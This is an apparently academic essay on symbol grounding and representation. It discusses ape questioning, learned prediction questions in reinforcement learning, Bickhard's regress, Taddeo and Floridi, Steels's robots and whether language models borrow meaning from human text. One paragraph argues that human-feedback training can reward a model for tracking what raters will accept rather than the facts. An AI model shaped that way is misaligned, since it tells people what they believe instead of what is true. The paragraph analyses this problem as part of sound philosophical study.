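In *Distributed Disconfirmation* (2016), Holbo asks whether apes that have learned some human language have ever asked people a question. He quotes the musicologist Joseph Jordania, who claimed in 2006 that such apes understand questions and often answer them well, but never ask any. The chimpanzee Nim knew words such as "what" and "where". Another chimpanzee, Sarah, sometimes took her trainers' word symbols, repeated their questions and answered them herself. But according to her trainers, Ann and David Premack, she never asked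 a question of her own, such as where a trainer was going.

The one possible exception Jordania knew of was the chimpanzee Lana, who produced the sequence "?You move food into room" when a food machine was broken. Jordania thought it odd that an ape would question a machine but never her trainers. The sequence could also be a request for food. In a comment on his own post, Holbo distinguishes asking someone to do something from asking them to tell you something, and only the second is clearly a question.

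Jordania's claim is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it rests on what researchers happened to report. Holbo was looking for someone to refute it, and he points out that a lack of proof that apes can do something does not show that they can't. The Premacks had described a good test, in which they would leave out an ape's usual food and see whether the ape asked where it was. They never put Sarah in that situation, because it was easier to teach her to answer questions.

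Jordania suggested that apes don't treat other minds as sources of information. In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported that bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. Apes therefore seem to track some of what others don't know, although helping a partner who lacks information is different from asking one for it. Even if Jordania is right, an ape that checks both hiding places before choosing may have a question that it tries to answer only by looking.

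### Questions that a network sets for itself

Some reinforcement learning researchers use "question" to mean the definition of a prediction and "answer" to mean the estimate. In 2004 Richard Sutton and Brian Tanner built this distinction into temporal-difference networks. A question network specifies what each unit should predict, and an answer network learns to make the predictions. For example, one unit might predict whether a robot's touch sensor will come on if the robot goes forward. Another might predict what the first unit's estimate will be after the robot turns left. Together they predict whether the robot would hit something if it turned left and then went forward.

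The researcher still has to choose the questions. Veeriah and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks*, developed a way for an agent to learn them. Their questions are general value functions, the predictions of future totals that a robot can learn without labels for its sensors. The agent has a main network, with parameters θ, which chooses actions and estimates the answers. A question network, with parameters η, determines which signals the agent should predict and how far ahead. In simplified form, the agent first improves its answers and then adjusts the questions:

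θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the error in the answers with respect to θ)

η′ = η − β × (gradient of the main task's loss at θ′ with respect to η).

Here α and β are small constants. The second step works because θ′ depends on η, so the agent can calculate how a slightly different question would have changed θ′ and, through it, performance on the main task. The agent therefore comes to favour questions whose answers are useful for training the main network. In experiments, predicting the answers to these questions was enough to build internal representations that supported the main task, and it worked better than several hand-designed prediction tasks. In Atari games, learning the questions alongside the main task helped the agent learn from less data.

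The choice of questions may matter less than this result suggests. In 2021 Zeyu Zheng and colleagues, including Veeriah, found that predicting randomly chosen features of future observations, after random sequences of actions, was competitive with well-known hand-designed tasks. Even if the agent doesn't need the answers, learning to predict almost anything about the environment can improve its network's representations.

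In work that Alexandra Kearney and colleagues published in 2022, an agent used the answers more directly: its predictions' estimates helped it decide what to do when its current observation was not enough. Using a similar gradient method, it learned to choose predictions that supplied the missing information, and it performed about as well as an agent whose predictions experts had specified. Such an agent can develop for itself a prediction that serves the same purpose as the lamp robot's memory bit.

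None of these methods gives the agent a question in Carruthers and Williams's sense. The definition of a prediction specifies what would count as an answer, but it doesn't make the agent search for one, and the agent goes on predicting after its estimates have become accurate. The lamp robot's search bit triggers a search but doesn't specify what would settle the matter. An engineer could combine the two by having the robot predict the probability that a left turn would earn the reward, and turn on the search bit whenever that probability was close to 0.5. The robot would then look for the lamp's colour when it was unsure which way to turn, and any source that moved the probability close to 0 or 1 would end the search.

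## Whether a designer, a reward or an observer is a hidden interpreter

Even if a robot searched for the lamp's colour whenever it was unsure, an engineer would still have provided its sensors, wiring and reward. A critic may therefore suspect that the robot's bits mean something only to the person who set the task or to someone who reads the results.

### Bickhard's regress

Bickhard, in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, turns this suspicion into a general argument. He starts from Morse code, in which three dots stand for the letter S. The dots are useful because a telegraph can send them, but they have a meaning only for people who already have the letter. The argument then goes as follows:

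1. An element of a code gets its content from another representation that it stands in for, so its user must already have that other representation.
2. The other representation may also belong to a code, but a chain of borrowing has to end somewhere.
3. Whatever is at the end of the chain does not borrow its content.
4. If it were an element of a code too, it would have to supply its own content. We could say only that X stands for whatever X stands for, which gives X no content.
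5. The most basic representations are therefore not elements of a code.

Bickhard adds that representation must have arisen at some point from things that represented nothing, and codes can't explain how. Saying that the basic representations are innate doesn't help, because the same problem would arise for evolution as for learning.

Bickhard also denies that correlation can end the chain. His *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* uses the example of a frog catching a fly. A scientist who can see both the light and the activity of the frog's neurons can treat the activity as a code for the light. The frog has only the activity, with nothing to compare it to. Similarly, the lamp robot's engineer can see both the lamp and the memory bit, but the process that sets the plan bit receives only the memory bit.

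In Bickhard's alternative, a system interacts with its surroundings and ends up in one of two internal states, A or B. The outcome sorts environments into two kinds, but the system has no description of either kind. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu (2023), in *Implicit Definition as Unifying Logic of Mental Representation*, compares this to the axioms of geometry, which pick out whatever satisfies them without naming particular objects. Suppose the system also has a goal, which it pursues with one strategy after A and another after B. Bickhard holds that content begins here, because the arrangement implies that the first strategy will work in environments that lead to A. That implication may be false, and if so the system can find out, because it will miss its goal.

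The lamp robot roughly fits this description while it is learning. A 1 in its memory bit implies that a left turn will earn the reward, and a missed reward shows that something was wrong, though not what. If the memory bit is wrong on 10% of trials and the wheels independently turn the wrong way on 5%, the robot misses the reward on 14% of trials, and the wrong memory bit causes 68% of these misses. On another 0.5% of trials, the two errors cancel out and the robot earns the reward even though the memory bit is wrong. If the engineer switches learning off, a missed reward no longer affects the robot.

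### What a reader needs to know

The first premise is true of Morse code, since a telegraph operator has to know the alphabet. But a reader in a signalling model needs only a disposition to respond to each signal and conditions under which the response succeeds. It doesn't need to know what the signal stands for. The urn rule gives the lamp robot both the disposition and the conditions. The process that reads the memory bit never uses an earlier representation of red, so there is no regress in which each representation borrows its meaning from another.

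Bickhard accepts much of this reply, since he writes that an element has content because of how a system uses it. His regress is therefore a good argument against labels and against theories that treat correlation as enough for content, but it doesn't refute theories based on use. He differs from Millikan mainly in requiring that a system be able to detect its own errors, because otherwise, he argues, the errors exist only for an observer. But a frog that swallows a speck has missed a meal whether or not anyone notices, and the history that makes this a failure doesn't depend on an observer either.

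Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that theories based on function face a regress of their own, because each relies at some step on a system already organised to represent things. On Dretske's account, for example, learning gives an internal state the function of indicating something, but the system must already have an architecture that can acquire such functions. In the lamp robot, the engineer supplied this architecture, which consists of the memory bit and the connections around it. Yet we can describe those parts as wires, probabilities and rewards without mentioning content, so the account presupposes a mechanism, not a system that already represents things.

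Wu is also asking about states that do more than a memory bit. These states must affect later processing because of what they are about, and their failures must register within the system's own organisation. They typically support inference and combine into larger thoughts. The urn rule doesn't explain how an agent comes to have them.

### Content that depends on interpretation

Some philosophers accept that content depends on interpretation but deny that this makes it unreal. In what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we predict what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. People do this with a chess computer when they expect it to defend its queen. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs, and there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them.

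Dennett argued in 1991 that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. An interpreter therefore can't find beliefs just anywhere. The waterfall that someone matched to the lamp fails this test, because its look-up table needs a new entry for every trial. The lamp robot barely passes, since "it remembers that the lamp was red" is hardly simpler than a description of its three rules. The same kind of description saves much more effort with a rat that reaches food by several routes. Dennett also accepted that two interpretations might predict equally well, in which case nothing would make one of them correct.

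Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker whose language was completely unknown. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time, which is possible only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker means. He also set a much higher standard for having thoughts than Dennett did, requiring that a creature be able to interpret the speech of others.

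Part of Davidson's reason was that a response has many causes. The memory bit responds to the lamp, but also to the light and to the current in the sensor, and nothing in a solitary robot seems to determine which of these its bit is about. Davidson thought that two creatures could settle this by reacting to the same object and to each other's reactions, which he called triangulation. If someone held a red torch against one robot's sensor, a second robot across the room would not respond to it, so only the lamp would regularly explain the responses of both. But two sensors on opposite sides of one robot could distinguish the lamp from the torch equally well, so this doesn't require an interpreter. Davidson also claimed that only communication gives a creature the idea of being wrong, but that claim concerns thinkers who have such ideas, and the lamp robot has none.

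Wu discusses Frances Egan's related view that content is something a theorist attributes to a mental state to explain it. Wu objects that we would still need to know what makes some systems suitable for this treatment. The lamp robot is suitable because of its wiring and perhaps its history of rewards. Defenders of use-based content point to the same facts, so the disagreement is about whether those facts are enough to settle what a bit means, not about whether someone has to be watching.

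### No meanings supplied from outside

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi make the strictest attempt to exclude hidden interpreters. Their zero semantical commitment condition requires that nobody build meanings into an agent and that nobody who already understands meanings supply them later. It allows the agent to have sensors, motors, memory and learning rules, as long as these don't already involve meanings.

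Taddeo and Floridi's "Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem" (2005) examines eight proposed solutions to that problem and concludes that all fail. Harnad's neural networks, for example, were supposed to learn what horses have in common. If a network learns from examples and has its answers corrected, whoever chose the examples and made the corrections has supplied the category. If it learns without corrections, it still has biases its designer built in, and someone has to check whether the groups it finds make sense.

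Two years later, Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposed an agent that was meant to pass their own test. It consists of two machines. The first moves around a laboratory, and each kind of action puts it into a particular internal state. The second receives a coarser version of this state, so a left turn of 32° may arrive simply as a left turn. It picks an unused symbol, pairs it with the state and stores the pair. The choice is arbitrary, since the symbol has no prior connection in meaning with the state, but it isn't random, because similar agents will pair similar symbols with similar states. When a similar state arrives later, the second machine reuses the stored symbol. If e is the interaction with the environment, f gives the first machine's state and g gives the symbol, then

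symbol = g(f(e)).

On this account, the symbol means the internal state and, through it, the action. Taddeo and Floridi stress that the agent's goals play no part at this stage. Even an accidental action can give a symbol its meaning.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, asks what would make such an association a symbol. A symbol can be used correctly or incorrectly, but nothing an agent without goals does counts as success or failure. Such an agent is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, and Taddeo and Floridi agree that a sunflower has no meanings. If the agent does have goals, they must have come from somewhere, and Müller thinks the condition rules out every source, including evolution.

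The objection is strong. The second machine keeps a consistent table of its own actions, but Taddeo and Floridi assign the symbols their meanings before anything depends on them. If the machine paired its symbol for a left turn with a right turn, the agent would have an ambiguous symbol, and it isn't clear why that would be a mistake. The lamp robot's plan bit can be wrong because it controls the wheels and the result either earns a reward or doesn't.

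Taddeo and Floridi use something like a reward to explain how agents could learn to reuse their symbols. The agents strengthen the pairings they use most, and the environment gives extra energy to agents that form stable pairings. They say that because the energy comes from the environment, no outsider has supplied a meaning. That seems reasonable, but by the same reasoning a battery charger that rewards correct turns should be acceptable too. The algorithm they rely on is a computer program, and a programmer entered the values of the environment's bonuses.

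### Robots that agree on words

The roboticist Luc Steels declared in 2008 that researchers had solved the symbol grounding problem. His robots had bodies, cameras and motors, and they developed words by playing language games without human help once an experiment had begun. In a typical game, one robot names an object it can see, and the other has to work out which one by trial and error. Over many games, the robots develop a shared vocabulary. This is Lewis's signalling game, with the objects in front of the camera as the states of the world.

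Müller objects that the programmers decided what would count as successful communication, and asks who it is a success for. He adds that Steels has modelled only what language does, and that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk. But some models do what they model, as a model of addition does when it adds. If whether a signal has meaning depends on how it is used, as theories like Millikan's hold, then robots that use words to find objects do refer to them. If meaning requires something more, such as understanding, Steels's language games don't provide it.

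A recent experiment shows how much such agreement can depend on what the agents share at the start. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught artificial agents invented words such as "slithy" from example pictures. All the agents saw the pictures through the same pretrained vision network, which did not change. They easily learned a word for one kind of thing, and could also learn one for two kinds that looked alike. When a word covered two kinds that looked very different, their accuracy approached chance.

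In a follow-up, Vera chose pairs for which visual similarity and similarity of meaning disagreed. Visual similarity explained 24.5% of the variation in accuracy that similarity of meaning left unexplained, while similarity of meaning explained 0.2% of what visual similarity left unexplained. Agents that had seen different examples still converged on the same words, but a comparison with agents that received no feedback showed that they did so mainly because of their shared vision. Taddeo and Floridi could call this shared vision a built-in resource. It makes some categories much easier to name than others, but it doesn't determine that "slithy" should go with frogs rather than ships.

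### What the reward fixes

Müller's question also applies to the lamp robot, since its engineer decided which turns would earn a reward. Picking out one of the robot's 64 possible combinations of rules takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits of information. The reward narrows the choice to four, which takes log₂ (64/4) = 4 bits. Chance supplies the other 2 bits, one for the code of each internal bit. The engineer's choice of reward therefore determines that the robot must distinguish red from green and which turn goes with each, but not which value stands for red, so she has to run trials to find that out, like anyone else.

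Suppose the robot's reward is battery charge, and a charger stands on the left whenever the lamp is red and on the right whenever it is green. Whether an engineer arranged this or some old machinery produced it by accident, the robot would go through the same training and end up with the same rules. The engineer's intentions can affect the robot only by determining which turns are rewarded, and the old machinery can determine that just as well. Rewarding turns therefore doesn't require an interpreter, even when a person does the rewarding.

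It is different if the engineer rewards the robot for what it writes in its memory:

| What earns the reward | Fixes which turn suits which colour? | Fixes which bit value goes with red? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the charger | Yes | No |
| Passing a program's check on the turn | Yes | No |
| Passing a program's check on the memory bit | No | Yes |

In the last case the engineer has chosen a code, much as the inventors of Morse code did, and the bit does nothing for the robot unless something reads it. A network that learns from a teacher to answer "horse" is in a similar position. Taddeo and Floridi's objection to outside help therefore applies much more strongly to training on names than to training on the results of actions.

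### Rewards and needs

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) see no difference in principle between an animal's needs and the reward an engineer gives a robot, though one might think the needs are the animal's own in a way the reward isn't the robot's. They argue that a system that only predicts symbols cannot rank situations as better or worse, so its values must come from something outside the symbols. Survival is one source of such values, but they regard it as just a very hard, long-term goal. They think a sufficiently complex goal in a digital world could also supply values.

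Others think survival is special. Müller mentions Ezequiel Di Paolo's objection that Steels's robots have no life to lose. In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) traces both function and representation to thermodynamics, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes up his account. An organism has to keep drawing energy from its surroundings, or it falls apart. On this view, it represents its surroundings by anticipating what it can do in them, as part of the activity that keeps it alive. Missing a meal is bad for the organism whatever anyone thinks of it, but when the lamp robot misses a reward, the only result may be that a number inside it stays the same.

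A robot that got its power from the charger would be somewhere in between. With an unreliable memory it would eventually stop, but it would not decay, and someone could start it again. Having something to lose is therefore a matter of degree. This difference is no reason to think that only the battery-powered robot's memory bit is about the lamp, since the same connection between the lamp and successful turns shaped both robots' bits. Needs provide a standard of success that doesn't depend on a designer, but a standard that a designer sets can still explain why a robot has the rules it has.

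Dennett argued that the origin of animals' needs gives their states no better claim to meaning than a robot's. In his thought experiment, you want to live to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen and build a robot to protect your capsule until then. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and make plans that you can't foresee, but all its purposes derive from yours. Evolution built animals in much the same way, as machines that preserve their genes. Dennett concluded that if the robot's states have only borrowed meaning because its purposes come from you, then ours do too, and we borrow it from a process that never meant anything.

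Unlike evolution, a designer has intentions, which can differ from the reward. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to turn left only after seeing red, but her program mistakenly rewards left turns after orange as well. The trained robot sets its memory bit to 1 for both colours. A 1 after orange is an error by the standard of her intention, but by the standard of the rewards that shaped the bit, a 1 means "red or orange" and is correct. Theories such as Dretske's and Millikan's can use the second standard for a robot that learns, as they do for an animal, so the engineer can find out what the bit stands for by looking at what she actually rewarded.

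### Meanings borrowed from text

People are harder to leave out of the explanation when an agent learns from what they have written. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models avoid the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded. People see snow, walk on it and hold each other accountable for what they say about it, whereas a language model learns only that people tend to write "snow is white" in certain contexts.

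They draw this as a diagram with two routes from a person's situation to a set of claims about the world, one through reading and one through asking a model. There is also an arrow for experience, which runs directly from people to the world, and the model's route doesn't include it. For a situation h, the model's answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every claim in it is one that a person could have drawn from reliable sources. By this test, a shop's support chatbot fails if it correctly answers a question about programming, because the shop's own documents don't cover the subject. The test therefore measures agreement with a chosen body of text. It can't show whether a model's internal states refer to anything, so the case against grounding rests on the missing arrow.

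Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training can connect a network's internal states to the world in the way reference requires. In Floridi and colleagues' summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière separate reference from four other kinds of grounding, which involve perception and movement, communication, sources of knowledge, and relations among words. They suggest that training on human feedback could supply reference, because it can give internal states functions that involve the world. Training on text alone might be enough in narrow domains where a network's states track something outside it, as the Othello network's states track the board. Floridi and colleagues reply that such links are still parasitic, because the model finds patterns in text written by people who had connected the words to the world themselves.

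A link can exist even when it runs through other people. Most people know about Napoleon only from what others have written, and their thoughts are still about him. Floridi and colleagues would answer that readers bring their own experience to the text. Their objection would then rest on experience rather than on the indirectness of the link.

Training on human feedback has a more specific problem because raters reward what they believe, even when it is false. Suppose they are wrong about 10% of the statements they judge. A model that tracked the facts perfectly would get their approval 90% of the time, while one that tracked their beliefs would get it every time. The reward then favours states that are about what raters will accept, though this usually coincides with the facts. Raters' false beliefs can't affect the reward in this way if it depends on whether a program runs or a robot reaches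 its charger, so the case for grounding through reward is stronger when the reward depends on such outcomes.

Floridi and colleagues doubt that cameras or a body would put a model in contact with the world. They discuss experiments in which a picture made the matching word easier for a model to predict, and disabling some of the components that carried the information weakened this effect. They reply that a picture is one more representation made by people, and that a robot processes sensor data without experiencing the world. But a human brain also receives only signals from its sense organs, so if processing signals rules out contact with the world, it does so for people too, unless experience makes the difference.

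### The same structure in words and pictures

Language models represent words as vectors, and the distances between the vectors reflect how people use them. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that separately trained networks arrive at similar arrangements, even when one learns from text and another from images. In one study, a simulated learner had to match two new words with two new pictures by comparing how each related to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision network's categories to a language model's without any paired examples. The resulting classifier labelled 51.1% of pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

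Ramidi and Scharp reject some researchers' conclusion that networks are converging on the underlying structure of reality, partly because "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents, although there are no dragons. They prefer a causal explanation, in which things people experience together also tend to appear together in what people write and photograph. They suggest that a word's place in such a pattern is enough to ground the word if the pattern has the right kind of cause.

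The lamp robot shows why what a state signals must depend partly on its cause. Two colours have only one distance between them, which stays the same if red and green are swapped, so structure alone can't determine which bit value goes with red. Three colours at three different distances allow only one of the six possible matchings. Ten categories have 3,628,800 matchings, and an irregular enough pattern of distances can pick out the right one. But matching words to pictures only relates two sets of representations. Both sets are connected to actual dogs because dogs helped to cause the pictures and the writing.

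That cause works through human experience, as Ramidi and Scharp say, so their evidence is compatible with the claim that models' grounding is borrowed. They also acknowledge that similar training methods might produce some of the similarity. Their proposal doesn't yet explain error. The words in a false sentence about dogs can all have vectors in the right places, so something besides the pattern must make the sentence false.

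### Grounding and feeling

Harnad came to hold that even a perfectly grounded robot might not mean anything by its symbols. By grounding, he meant the ability to recognise and deal with the things the symbols name. He argued that meaning something also feels like something, and that a robot could have the ability without the feeling. That feeling would be what the man in Searle's room lacks when he hands out correct Chinese answers, since he has no experience of understanding them. Harnad's view also explains why Floridi and colleagues are unimpressed by robots.

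Müller agrees that the experience of understanding is part of what people call understanding. He therefore divides the grounding problem in two, as David Chalmers divided the problem of consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce the role of meaning in an agent's behaviour. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning, which would require explaining conscious experience. Müller thinks that evolutionary robotics hasn't addressed the hard problem and that researchers should work on the easy one. On this division, Steels may have made progress on the easy problem without answering Searle.

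Critics who explain content by function deny that content requires feeling. Scientists attribute content to early stages of vision that nobody experiences, and use that content to explain why people misjudge the length of a line. Someone who thinks content requires feeling has to either treat these descriptions as useful fictions or say that the states get their content from experiences they contribute to. Searle took a position of the second kind. He held that unconscious states can be about things only if they could in principle become conscious.

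The feeling of understanding also doesn't determine what a person understands. Someone who thinks that a fortnight is forty nights may feel just as sure of the word as anyone else. If the lamp robot felt a twinge after every red lamp, the twinge alone would not be about the lamp, and the robot would still have to learn to turn left after it. Harnad can accept this, because he claims only that feeling is necessary for meaning. But his view has the awkward consequence that two robots could have the same wiring, training and behaviour while only one of them meant anything by its bits, and no test of what they do could show which one.
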